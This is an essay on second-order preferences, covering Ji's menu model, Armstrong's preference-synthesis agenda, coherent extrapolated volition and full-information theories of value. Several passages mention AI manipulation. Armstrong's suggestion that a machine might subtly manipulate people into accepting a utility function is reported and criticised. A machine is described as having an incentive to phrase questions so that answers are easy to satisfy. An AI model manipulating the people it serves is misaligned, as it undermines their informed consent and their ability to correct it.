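Ji uses a model to try to show what second-order preferences add to an account of choice. In this model, preferring a preference means preferring to behave as if one had it. A person evaluates acts of choosing, each written (x, A), which means taking option x from menu A. Ji imagines Amy judging Bob's choices, where Amy and Bob may be the same person.

Suppose Amy wants a business partner who cares about money. One candidate chose $10 over nothing, and another chose $20 over $30. Amy prefers the first candidate, who showed a preference for money, even though the second ended up with more.

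Ji's main assumption, called relativity, is that for any two menus, Amy can find a choice from each that she considers equally good. It follows that taking the only thing on offer is equally good whatever the thing is, because Bob had nothing to give up. Together with conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, the assumption leads to the formula

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v represents the ideal ranking, the one Amy thinks Bob should have. The reference option r(A) is the choice from menu A that would earn him neither credit nor blame.

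Say that a drinker thinks she ought to prefer coffee to beer, with v(coffee) = 5 and v(beer) = 1, and that a café offers both. If her reference is the best option on the menu, which is coffee, then

V(coffee, A) = 5 − 5 = 0 and V(beer, A) = 1 − 5 = −4.

She gets no credit for the coffee and feels guilty if she takes the beer. If her reference is the worst option, which is beer, then

V(coffee, A) = 5 − 1 = 4 and V(beer, A) = 1 − 1 = 0.

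Now she is proud of choosing coffee and doesn't blame herself for choosing beer.

These attitudes lead to different choices of café. In a café that serves only beer, a drinker scores 0 with either reference. Someone prone to guilt who expects to give in would rather go there than to a café that also serves coffee, where drinking beer scores −4. Someone prone to pride has a reason to choose the café that serves both, because coffee scores 4 there but 0 where it is the only drink.

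Ji doubts that people take the same attitude to every menu, because hardly anyone is proud of choosing clean water over polluted water. In a more flexible version of the model, the reference depends on what tempts the person. If u measures how tempting each option is, then

v(r(A)) = max(v + u) − max u,

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. If neither drink tempts her, the reference value is 5 − 0 = 5, and coffee earns her nothing. If beer has a pull of 2 and coffee has none, the reference value is 5 − 2 = 3, so coffee scores 2 and beer −2. If the pull of beer rises to 6, the reference value is 7 − 6 = 1, so coffee scores 4 and beer 0. The stronger the temptation, the prouder she is of resisting it and the less she blames herself for giving in.

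If the menu never changes, none of this shows up in her choices. The reference drops out when we compare two choices from the same menu:

V(x, A) − V(y, A) = v(x) − v(y).

In the café with both drinks, coffee scores 4 higher than beer in every version of the model. A drinker who cares only about preferring the right thing ranks her choices exactly as if she simply preferred coffee. Ji proves that when the menu is fixed, this kind of second-order preference is indistinguishable from a first-order one, and suggests that this is why critics found the extra level redundant. Jeffrey's smoker, for example, always chooses from the same two options, smoking and abstaining.

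Changing the menu can reveal the difference. Suppose a man must divide money with a stranger, and can choose £5 each or £6 for himself and £4 for the stranger. His own share, which tempts him, is u, and the stranger's share is v. The reference value is 10 − 6 = 4, so he scores 5 − 4 = 1 for choosing the fair split. Now add an option that gives them £7 each. The reference value rises to 14 − 7 = 7, and he scores 7 − 7 = 0 for choosing the new option, because he gives up nothing. If he cares enough about his pride, he will want the £7 option taken off the menu, which he would have no reason to want if he ranked only the payouts.

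Ji sets out ways to look for such people. A man who removes the £7 option himself may feel responsible for the lost money, but an experimenter could avoid this complication by assigning the menus at random and asking people how they feel about each choice they might make.

So Ji can answer the claim that second-order preferences could never affect behaviour. But the model doesn't show that these preferences need their own utility function, since V is itself a utility function. Its outcomes are pairs of an option and a menu, just as the smoker's are pairs of an act and a state of mind. The model also leaves out some of what interested Frankfurt. Ji gives the example of a killer who has decided not to kill but still wishes he didn't want to. He already behaves as if he didn't want to kill, so V can't represent his wish.

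### How many levels are there?

A woman who wishes she enjoyed parties may decide there is nothing wrong with staying in, and start to want to be rid of that wish. This new want is a third-order preference. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) suggests that the desire to be consistent is another, since it concerns how people resolve conflicts among their preferences.

Jeffrey's notation allows any number of levels, but human memory limits how many people can use. Three options have 6 possible rankings, if we ignore ties. Those 6 rankings can be put in 720 orders, and the number of ways to order those 720 has more than 1,700 digits. Psychologists have suggested that about three levels is a realistic limit for most people, though this is an informed guess. Even at the second level, most people's preferences are probably incomplete. Someone may have firm views about their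 smoking and their temper but none about most of the other preferences they could have.

The levels caused more trouble for Frankfurt than they do for a decision theorist. If an addict's desire to refrain is his own because a second-order volition supports it, we can ask what makes that volition his own, and adding a third-order volition only raises the same question again. Frankfurt first answered that a person can end the regress by committing decisively to one of their desires. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Watson called this arbitrary and that Frankfurt later admitted the idea was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then proposed that people identify with a desire when they are satisfied with it, which requires no further desire, only the absence of any urge to change. Peeters thinks Frankfurt's attempts stop the regress but don't explain what makes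 someone a person.

A utility function over whole worlds avoids the regress, because one ranking can compare worlds that differ at any level of preference. But it does so by not giving any level authority over the others, and Frankfurt wanted to explain that authority.

Preferences about preferences may not deserve priority over ordinary ones. *Stanovich on CEV*, a LessWrong post, quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich's comparison of self-criticism with repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors have to stand on some planks while they mend others and may be standing on a rotten one. Stanovich argues that people can pick up harmful ideas from others at the higher levels too. For example, a girl with anorexia may wish that she never felt hungry, and this second-order desire is more dangerous to her than the hunger.

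### Evidence that people have them

Many smokers resemble the one in Jeffrey's example. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues (2004) surveyed more than 8,000 smokers by telephone in Canada, the United States, Britain and Australia. About 90 per cent agreed that they would not have started smoking if they had to do it over again. This is not quite a meta-preference, because someone can regret the effects of a habit without wishing that they enjoyed it less.

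Some smokers will also risk their own money to quit. Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance would go to charity if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Eleven per cent of those offered the account signed up. Smokers who were offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. The people who signed up were trying to control their own future choices, as the chess player does when she asks for shorter games. But the contract penalised smoking and did nothing about the craving, so a smoker could have signed it just because she wanted to be healthy, without having any preference about her own desires.

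Heyman (2017) proposes looking for addicts who do not want to desire drugs and who succeed in ending their craving, a test closer to Frankfurt's idea. Dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years, so there should be many people to study. But the wish would count as evidence of a meta-preference only if it helped end the craving. A new job or the fear of prison might have ended it anyway.

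People's attitudes to menus offer some indirect evidence. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues surveyed people in several countries for *Freedom Counts* and found that an overwhelming majority value freedom of choice in itself. The evidence is indirect because Ji's pride-prone drinker would share this attitude with anyone who likes to decide things for themselves.

In an experiment by Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006), people who were about to divide $10 with a stranger could instead take $9 and leave, in which case the stranger would never hear about the game. About a third took the $9, although they could have stayed and kept all $10. They behaved like the guilt-prone drinker who picks the café without coffee. But in another version, the stranger would not hear about the game whatever they chose, and almost nobody paid to leave. So most of those who left were probably worried about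 what the stranger would think of them rather than about falling short of their own ideals.

Even when someone clearly has a meta-preference, other people may not accept it as what she really wants. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes a heroin addict called Sandra who wishes she didn't crave the drug. Most people think the craving isn't part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case, so that Sandra is repelled by heroin but wishes she weren't, because her friends all use it. People tend to think the repulsion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it. In another version, Sandra feels drawn to one university subject but concludes on reflection that she should study a different one. When neither subject seems better, people tend to side with her unreflective urge.

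Knobe thinks this happens because people identify someone's true self with whatever draws that person towards the good. His explanation is about how onlookers judge Sandra, so it doesn't show that she lacks second-order desires. But it is a reason to be suspicious when the first LessWrong commenter explains what people "truly" value. Someone who tells a smoker that she doesn't really want to smoke may be relying on their own opinion of smoking rather than hers.

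## How should conflicts between preferences and meta-preferences be settled?

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner calls smoking a "very clear-cut example" of a meta-preference. If a smoker wishes she didn't crave cigarettes, few people would object to an assistant that put her wish ahead of her craving. The right choice is less clear for a man who loves spending money on himself but wishes he were more generous. He isn't addicted to spending, and the wish may be a notion he picked up at school and never examined. A rule that always favours the meta-preference can let a passing wish override a lifelong pleasure, but always favouring the first-order preference gives the wish no weight.

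The most detailed proposal for settling such cases is a research agenda that Stuart Armstrong published in 2019, two years after he and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what someone values. He wants a procedure that turns one person's preferences, including meta-preferences, into a single utility function for a machine to act on. He doesn't expect the result to be elegant. In an earlier version, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), he asked only that it be adequate, meaning that it avoids disaster by the person's current standards and gives any strong value a strong influence unless the person's other values oppose it.

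### From partial preferences to a total

Armstrong's method starts from what he calls partial preferences. In the Future of Life Institute's interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who would rather go to the cinema with a friend than without. The person has a small mental model that contains the film, themselves and the friend but leaves out almost everything else, and they judge one version of it better than the other. Armstrong defines such judgements as preferences, and admits that this is a normative assumption. His earlier theorem doesn't rule out this approach, because it covers only what people do, and mental models are part of how they think.

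To find these models, a machine would have to work out what a given pattern of brain activity represents. Armstrong suggests testing each guess by its predictions. If a pattern supposedly stands for hunger but never predicts eating, the guess is wrong. Nobody can yet do this for more than fragments of a person's thinking. Armstrong considers finding the models the more important half of the project, although people argue more about how to combine the pieces.

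People have never considered most of the comparisons a machine would need, so it would have to ask them hypothetical questions, and asking about a preference can create it. Armstrong imagines that someone who has never thought about liposuction will turn against it if first told that lazy people can use it to cheat, but accept it if told that efficient people can use it to optimise. A machine that must later satisfy people's answers has an incentive to phrase its questions so that the answers are easy to satisfy. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong worked out when this incentive arises and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. The agenda also restricts the questions to short ones that don't put the person in an unusual frame of mind.

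The procedure then generalises preferences, so a woman's reluctance to walk down a particular alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. It also removes mistakes. If a man wants to date someone only because he wrongly thinks it would make him happy and respected, the procedure keeps his wishes for happiness and respect but steers him away from the date.

Values are difficult to generalise to situations far from everyday life. Wei Dai, who writes on LessWrong about philosophy and AI, values happy conscious experiences but has no idea how to tell whether an arbitrary physical system is having one. Armstrong agreed that machine learning could not yet settle such questions. He later worked on extending concepts to situations where they break down, and in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) he compares this to how physicists adapted the concept of energy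 to relativity. Physicists could check the altered concept against measurements, but it isn't obvious what an altered concept of happiness could be checked against.

Before adding the preferences together, the procedure has to put them on a common scale. Armstrong currently gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0, then multiplies by a weight for how strongly the person feels. He says he has found no scale with all the properties one would want, and the scores on this one depend on which outcomes we count as possible. Suppose a man can buy things worth 0, 5 or 10 to him. The average is 5, so they score −1, 0 and 1. If we also count a villa worth 25 to him that he can't afford, the average rises to 10 and the same three things score about −0.67, −0.33 and 0. The gap between the worst and the best of them shrinks from 2 to about 0.67, so his preference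 among them counts for less relative to his other preferences.

Adding also allows a large gain on one preference to make up for a total loss on another. Armstrong accepts this for preferences about the world but not for preferences about what sort of person to be, which he thinks are more fragile. He combines those with a smoothed minimum, a formula that depends mostly on the least satisfied preference. If a woman wants to be both honest and brave, making her much braver would then not make up for making her dishonest.

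### How much can a wish change?

Meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of other preferences. Suppose the man's preference for spending on himself has a weight of 6 and his preference for giving has a weight of 4. A strong wish to be generous multiplies the first by 0.75 and the second by 1.5, so giving outweighs spending on himself by 6 to 4.5. A weak wish multiplies them by 0.95 and 1.1, so spending on himself still outweighs giving, by 5.7 to 4.4.

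| Wish to be generous | Weight of spending | Weight of giving | Given away from £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | £40 |
| Weak | 5.7 | 4.4 | £44 |
| Strong | 4.5 | 6 | £57 |

If he can do only one of the two, the weak wish leaves spending ranked above giving, and the strong wish reverses the ranking. The ranking reverses when the wish raises the weight of giving relative to spending by a factor of more than 6/4, or 1.5. The strong wish raises it by a factor of 2 and the weak one by about 1.16. The last column assumes that he can divide the money and that each extra pound matters less than the one before. If putting £x to a use is worth that use's weight times ln x, he does best by dividing the money in proportion to the weights. Armstrong has this kind of division in mind when he says that contradictory preferences usually allow a compromise.

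A meta-preference does not automatically outrank the preferences it is about. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person. This gives some protection to the girl with anorexia who wishes she never felt hungry, provided that her desire to eat and stay alive is strong enough, but if the wish is stronger, it prevails under this procedure.

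The procedure also distinguishes between wanting the opposite of something and wanting not to care about it. "I want to be fat" opposes "I want to be thin", but "I don't want to care about my weight" opposes both, and can lower the weight given to each preference only as far as zero. If the man wished he didn't care about buying things, that wish could at most make him indifferent to shopping.

Someone has to choose the multipliers. A brain scan might one day show how strongly the man wishes to be generous, but it wouldn't show whether that strength should multiply the weight of giving by 1.1 or by 1.5. Armstrong concedes that such choices are somewhat arbitrary and hopes that any sensible set of them will give an acceptable result. That seems plausible when the difference is between giving away £44 and £57. It seems less plausible when the man is deciding whether to leave his job for a charity,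 because he must either leave or stay.

People can also have meta-preferences about the procedure itself, and strong ones may change it. For example, a philosopher may want simple principles to count for more, or higher-level preferences to count for more than lower-level ones. Armstrong's defaults apply to anyone without such views.

### Why a utility function at all?

Armstrong knows that human preferences are nothing like a utility function, but he wants one because he expects it to be stable. Someone with cyclic preferences may swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then notice the cycle and stop wherever they happen to be, so what they end up wanting depends on the order of the offers. He expects people to face the same pressure to resolve inconsistencies once they can alter their own minds, and he would rather choose the resulting preferences than let them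 drift. Utility functions are also easier to transfer between situations or agents.

This is a good argument against cycles but a weaker one against gaps, because people with gaps in their preferences can avoid losses by following Thornley's rule about options they have already turned down. Armstrong has said he is unsure whether partial preferences need to be completed before they are combined.

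One reader of the agenda doubted that a utility function was the right kind of object. Suppose we want a robot that accepts correction. Accepting correction is part of how the robot makes decisions, so it is natural to score its decision process. To turn that score into a utility function, we have to translate it into a score for states of the world, and each translation can introduce errors that a clever robot may exploit. Armstrong generally answers such doubts by arguing that a utility function can express almost anything. A strict rule becomes a function that gives 1 for obeying it and 0 for breaking it, and if someone wants their tastes to depend on the order in which they encounter things, their function can include that order.

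Armstrong is right about what utility functions can express, since one can be found for anything, even a stone. But the reader was asking whether people could write the function down correctly, and he grants that something may be lost in constructing it.

### Preferences that refer to each other

The weights are easy to calculate if the preferences form a hierarchy in which each one applies only to those below it, but real preferences may not. A woman might want her values to be simple and also want to protect their variety, so each wish counts against the other. We can't calculate the weight of either wish without first knowing the other's.

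In 2018 Armstrong proposed putting the preferences in some order and going through them one at a time:

adjusted weight = max(0, own weight + endorsements from preferences earlier in the order).

An endorsement is negative when the earlier preference opposes the later one. We repeat the calculation for every possible order and average the results. Suppose the wishes for simplicity and variety both start with a weight of 3, and each reduces the other's weight by its own. Whichever goes first keeps its 3 and the other falls to 0, so each averages 1.5 over the two orders.

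A commenter on *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* suggested using levels instead, and repeatedly judging every preference by the latest weights of the others. In this example, both wishes fall to 0, return to 3 because nothing opposes them, and keep alternating for ever. The commenter recognised that the method might not converge. It does converge if simplicity starts at 4 and variety at 3, with final weights of 4 and 0, whereas averaging over orders gives 2.5 and 1.5. The two methods are both reasonable, but they give different answers on whether the woman's wish for variety should count at all.

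Neither method deals well with a preference that applies to itself. "Simple meta-preferences should count for less" is a simple meta-preference, so the more weight we give it, the more we have to reduce that weight. In 2018 Armstrong set every preference's endorsement of itself to zero, and in 2019 he left the general problem open.

### Does the procedure fix people's values too soon?

Dai's main objection is that the scheme uses each person's present meta-preferences to decide their final values, and many people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Dai would worry less about applying the scheme to the philosopher William MacAskill, who wants to work out his values by doing philosophy. But a machine that followed his wishes would need to do philosophy well, and nobody knows how to teach it that. If competition leads people to use the scheme anyway, it could lock in their values before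 anyone knows how to reflect on them properly. And if moral realism is true, so that some moral claims are correct whatever anyone wants, the locked-in values could be badly wrong.

Armstrong replied that where someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. This helps, but someone other than that person has to judge which meta-preferences are terrible. He also said he would defer to a moral theory if anyone gave him compelling reasons for it, which he thought very unlikely. He expected the procedure to produce something MacAskill would find understandable but untidy.

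Another commenter pointed out that every approach, even one that first teaches machines to do philosophy, must eventually rely on a method that people chose in advance. Dai hoped that the right way of doing philosophy might one day be as widely accepted as the methods of science. Failing that, Dai wanted countries to coordinate so that nobody had to hurry. In *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), Dai compares the situation to cryptography, where amateurs are often sure of ciphers that an expert can break. As an intern, Dai quickly broke a random number generator that its inventor had insisted on using. Philosophers can rarely refute one another so conclusively, so Dai advises building systems whose results would be acceptable under every plausible view of what values are.

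Armstrong's standard is lower, since he asks only for a result acceptable by the person's current values. That might be enough if people could revise the result later, but he chose a utility function because it resists revision, which also makes its mistakes hard to correct. He acknowledges that people want to keep learning morally and that his agenda captures only part of this. They can still learn facts that change what they do, for example, but it is harder to allow deeper changes without letting their values drift at random.

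Charlie Steiner raised a different objection in *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*. People often say things about how to reason about values that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them, so adding steps that rely on such statements made Steiner trust the machine less. Steiner also thought that the agenda had too many hand-designed parts, and recalled that image recognition improved when researchers gave up on such parts and used larger models with more computing power. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong answered a similar point by noting that researchers can check whether a program has recognised an image. They have no such check for human values, so more data won't show which way of combining them is right.

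### Refusing to have one's values changed

Armstrong expects most people to reject any utility function a machine presents as theirs, just because a machine presented it. He suggests letting them help build the function, and adds that if it seemed safe, we might want the machine to subtly manipulate them into accepting it. A reader replied that people who discovered this would trust the machine less, and asked why they shouldn't just change the function when they disagreed with it. Letting people change it seems better, because a procedure meant to respect their meta-preferences shouldn't manipulate them into giving one up.

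The LessWrong commenter who would turn down utopia was refusing a larger change, one to the values themselves. Suppose a violinist could take a drug that would make him lose interest in music and love filing. By his present values, a life of playing scores 6 and a life of filing scores 1. After the drug, he would give filing a 9. He refuses, which is consistent because he is choosing by his present values. The 9 belongs to a different utility function, and as with the two travellers and their holidays, the preferences alone don't put the two functions on one scale. He may refuse even if he would certainly be happier filing, because he may care about music as well as happiness.

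A different drug would make him enjoy practising scales, so that he played better. That life scores 8 by his present values. If he refuses this drug too, he must either put a value of more than 2 on keeping his values as they are or follow a rule against changing them. The commenter made the same distinction between changes that would thwart their current values and changes that would serve them.

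However, consistency is no evidence that a person's values are good, because any set of values that includes a strong preference for its own survival will be consistent in this way. A man who despises his neighbours for their religion could use the same reasoning to avoid having dinner with them, since he might come to like them, and by his present values that would be a loss. The stubbornness that keeps a decent person from joining a cult also makes it harder for families to persuade cult members to leave.

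If the man despises his neighbours because he believes something false about them, Armstrong's procedure would correct the belief and remove whatever rests on it. He may also have conditional meta-preferences. *Conditional meta-preferences* gives examples such as wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disasters. Someone with wishes like these has already agreed to some changes, and would go against his own meta-preference if he refused to listen to the argument. But another example is a person who wants to keep believing something despite strong evidence, unless most of their friends give it up. A man like that, with no false beliefs to correct, would keep his contempt. Armstrong accepts this, and says that a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted.

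### Whose preferences count, before or after?

People also make choices that change their own preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), describe Anne, who would rather travel than have a child, but expects that she would prefer settling down if she had one. She has to decide which of these preferences to act on.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs answers that Anne should act on her present preferences, because a rational person maximises expected utility by the utilities she has now, even if that frustrates her later self. Anne's present preferences may already include concern for her later self, and then counting the later preferences separately would count them twice. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that people sometimes resent their future selves. A man who loves his work might save less to stop his older self from retiring to go fishing.

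Edna Ullmann-Margalit would have Anne use her higher-order preferences to decide which of the two people she would prefer to be. But motherhood may change those preferences as well, so the same problem arises for them. It is also unclear whether higher-order preferences deserve priority, since Anne might want to be someone who loves family life and then be miserable in it.

L. A. Paul thinks the difficulty starts earlier, because having a first child is a transformative experience, which teaches people something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about most. Anne therefore can't assign a utility to it by imagining what it would be like. Paul suggests Anne ask instead whether she wants to discover what it is like and who she would become. Strohmaier and Messerli find a tension here, because Paul also thinks an authentic choice requires imagining the outcomes, and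 wanting to discover something doesn't involve imagining it.

Richard Pettigrew thinks Anne can learn from other people. If 40 per cent of parents like her give parenthood a utility of 2 and the rest give it 4, she can use the average, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2. This requires comparing utilities between people, which preferences alone don't allow. Still, Paul's barrier may be less serious than it looks, because Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredict their future happiness about as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones.

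Once she has the numbers, Pettigrew would have Anne average over her past, present and future selves. Suppose that her past and future selves give settling down 2 and travelling 1, her present self gives them 1 and 2, and the weights are 0.1 for the past, 0.6 for the present and 0.3 for the future. Then

settling down: 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.4

travelling: 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.6

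and she travels. With these utilities, her present self gets its way whenever it has more than half the weight. Pettigrew gives more weight to selves who share more of her memories and values, so the more a change would transform her, the less the transformed Anne counts.

Armstrong has taken both sides. His 2019 agenda builds the utility function from what a person prefers at about one moment, which is close to Isaacs's view. In 2018 he also counted the values that the person would probably come to hold, provided that the machine had not steered the person towards them. Under that version, if someone is equally likely to end up caring about something completely or not at all, the machine gives it half weight, which matches neither outcome. *Models of preferences in distant situations* adds the complication that people can be wrong about their later selves. A rich person may say they would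 save if they were poor, when in fact they would spend.

Strohmaier and Messerli's own model is a middle course between freezing values and letting them drift. People have different degrees of commitment to their preferences, and an experience changes a preference only if it is intense enough to outweigh the commitments it would break. For example, two medical students see a patient die, an experience with an intensity of 7 that pushes them towards physics. Doyle, whose commitment to medicine is 6, switches, while Paris, whose commitment is 8, stays. Used as advice, the model implies that a minor experience, such as a paper cut, shouldn't make anyone change degrees. Strohmaier and Messerli present the model as a hypothesis that still needs testing. It also has a gap as advice, because propaganda can be as intense as seeing a patient die without teaching its audience anything true.

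Counting the preferences of later selves also lets anyone who can shape those selves influence the decision. Strohmaier and Messerli add a second possible future Anne, who gives settling down a 5 and shares the future's weight equally with the first. The total for settling down rises from 1.4 to 1.85, so Anne should now have the child. It seems right to count that enthusiasm if she would develop it by herself. But a person or machine able to make her adore any life could promise a future Anne who gives that life a 50, and so justify the change before making it. Giving unfamiliar selves less weight only raises the number required, unless utilities are capped. Isaacs's rule avoids this problem, but it gives no weight to the preferences of the future Anne who will have to live with the choice.

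## Would people's values become coherent if they knew more and thought longer?

Anne's choice between travelling and having a child sets her present preferences against those of someone she might become. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is based on the wishes she would have if she knew more and had thought for longer, though she may never become that person. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed CEV as the goal for a superintelligent machine, hoping that people's extrapolated wishes would agree far more than their present ones do.

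Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal also requires the machine to work out what people would want if they thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky includes the last condition because people form their views around other people, and extrapolating someone alone would be like raising them in a padded cell.

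Meta-preferences matter most when someone wishes to be a different person. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalises the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If that hope would grow stronger as he matured, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The machine would also have to find out whether Fred wants a given desire to count before working out what follows from his desires. Fred's meta-preference changes which version of him the machine consults, instead of changing the weights of his other preferences as it would in Armstrong's procedure.

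Yudkowsky introduced three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation, and expected to replace them with something more principled:

- Spread is unpredictability. Fred may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events that nobody can foresee.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred would not want the banana if he got it, and would complain if he didn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at a long distance he would find the wish incomprehensible.

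Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance. Yudkowsky puts his wish to spare Steve at a medium distance.

### What happens when extrapolated wishes disagree

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought that hatred tends to cancel out, since two groups that hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This last reason is weaker than it looks, because a missionary and an atheist may both love everyone and still disagree about whether to convert people.

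Where disagreement remains, the strength and clarity of a preference count under Yudkowsky's original rules, as well as the number of people who hold it. A mild, muddled preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

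Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, he argued, the machine should leave the question open or shut down safely, and the programmers must not force an answer. He also accepted that people might agree on something bad. If 80 per cent of extrapolated people were selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20 per cent. As a possible safeguard, he suggested a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and could reject it but not change it.

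Yudkowsky argued against extrapolating each person separately and giving everyone their own wish. A collective procedure could later become an individual one by vote, but an individual procedure could not revise the rules by which people's wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. For the same reason, he wanted CEV to choose its own successor. He demoted the rules about agreement two days after drafting them, because requiring compromise might make it too hard to replace bad rules with better ones.

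### What the proposal needs from utility functions

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does not require people to have utility functions now. Yudkowsky wrote that human psychology "doesn't run on utility functions", and used them only to illustrate what a short list of moral principles would miss. In his example, if a person's concerns had 245 components and programmers captured ten of them, the machine would ignore the other 235. CEV also does not need complete preferences, since it can leave a question open. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want it to satisfice, or aim for good enough rather than best, by giving emergency help without deciding their futures for them.

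A machine that acts on people's extrapolated values needs facts about what they would want after specified changes, such as learning more, and those facts must be stable enough to predict. To weigh strong wishes against weak ones, it also needs a common scale. Suppose 60 people have a mild preference and 10 have a strong contrary one. If a mild preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 8, the minority wins by 80 to 60. If we double the majority's unit, the majority wins by 120 to 80. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, each person's unit is arbitrary, so even perfectly coherent extrapolated preferences would not provide a common scale.

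### Advisers with full information

Philosophers had already used idealised people to define what is good for someone, or what someone has reason to do. In *Facts and Values*, Railton (2003) discusses non-moral goodness, the kind at issue when people ask what kinds of lives are good to lead. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* summarises his account as follows: something is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to desire it.

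Railton's 1986 example is a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids. He needn't want them for himself, since he may not be thirsty.

David Lewis proposed in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining it as fully as possible. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, so a smoker's wish to be rid of her craving bears more directly on her values than the craving does. In the 1990s, Michael Smith defined a person's reasons by what a fully rational version of them would advise. He imagined a squash player who has just lost and is furious. The player's fully rational self would calmly shake the winner's hand, but would advise the real player to leave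 because he might hit the winner if he went near him.

Smith thought that fully rational people would agree about what to do in any given situation, and that if they would not, the kind of reasons we ordinarily talk about do not exist. Lewis left open whether everyone would value the same things. CEV can tolerate more disagreement than Smith's theory, but a machine that acts on what people agree on would be of little use if they agreed on nothing.

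### Can one adviser judge every life?

Suppose a man wonders whether he would be better off as a monk in a remote monastery or as a touring musician. His ideal adviser would have to know what both lives are like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that no adviser could have this knowledge.

Reading about the lives may not be enough, because some experiences teach people things they could not learn otherwise. The adviser could instead live both lives. If he remembers the concerts while he is a monk, he does not have the experience of a monk who has never heard an amplifier. If he forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, he has both the monk's verdict and the musician's, and if they conflict he still needs a way to weigh them.

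Connie Rosati added in 1995 that how people judge a remembered experience depends on their temperament. A shy adviser and a gregarious one could remember the same silent winter and disagree about how good it was. An adviser whose temperament let them appreciate every possible life might be so unlike the person they were supposed to advise that it is unclear why that person should care what the adviser wants for them.

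*Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post by gwern, collects replies to these arguments. Stephen Campbell suggests that the adviser compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, much as people do when comparing ice creams. Anton Tupa thinks that an adviser can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard no moral theory could meet. A commenter adds that if well-informed versions of a person disagree about which life to recommend, we can call the lives incomparable, just as we accept that some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

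These replies work well for a machine choosing between courses of action, which might need only a rough judgement that the man would hate the monastery. They work less well for a definition of his good. If his good simply is whatever the adviser wants for him, the adviser can't be wrong about it, so gwern can't allow for errors without another standard to measure them by. Yudkowsky avoids this difficulty because he says that CEV has no moral authority and that nobody need change their opinions to match it.

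Railton has more trouble avoiding the worry that an informed self would be too different from the actual person, which Shemmer (2011) also discusses in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. Railton's wording helps a little, since his adviser must consider what to want if he were back in the actual person's circumstances, with that person's limitations. An adviser who has come to find ordinary conversation unbearable could still recommend it to a man who enjoys it, but he would be choosing for the man with values that the man may not recognise.

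### Choosing how to idealise

In 2005, David Enoch asked why a theory on which people's attitudes create value should idealise those attitudes. We check a watch's battery because we want the watch to show the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, if a person's attitudes create value, we need a reason to prefer the attitudes they would have after reflection to the ones they have now.

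Fred's case is easy because correcting his belief about the boxes serves his existing desire for the diamond. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to basing values on idealised attitudes, points out that most idealising must also settle conflicts between a person's values, and the person may have no existing goal by which to judge the result. He imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that turns most altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's ideal self would read it, because she might call it brainwashing beforehand but would call it an insight afterwards.

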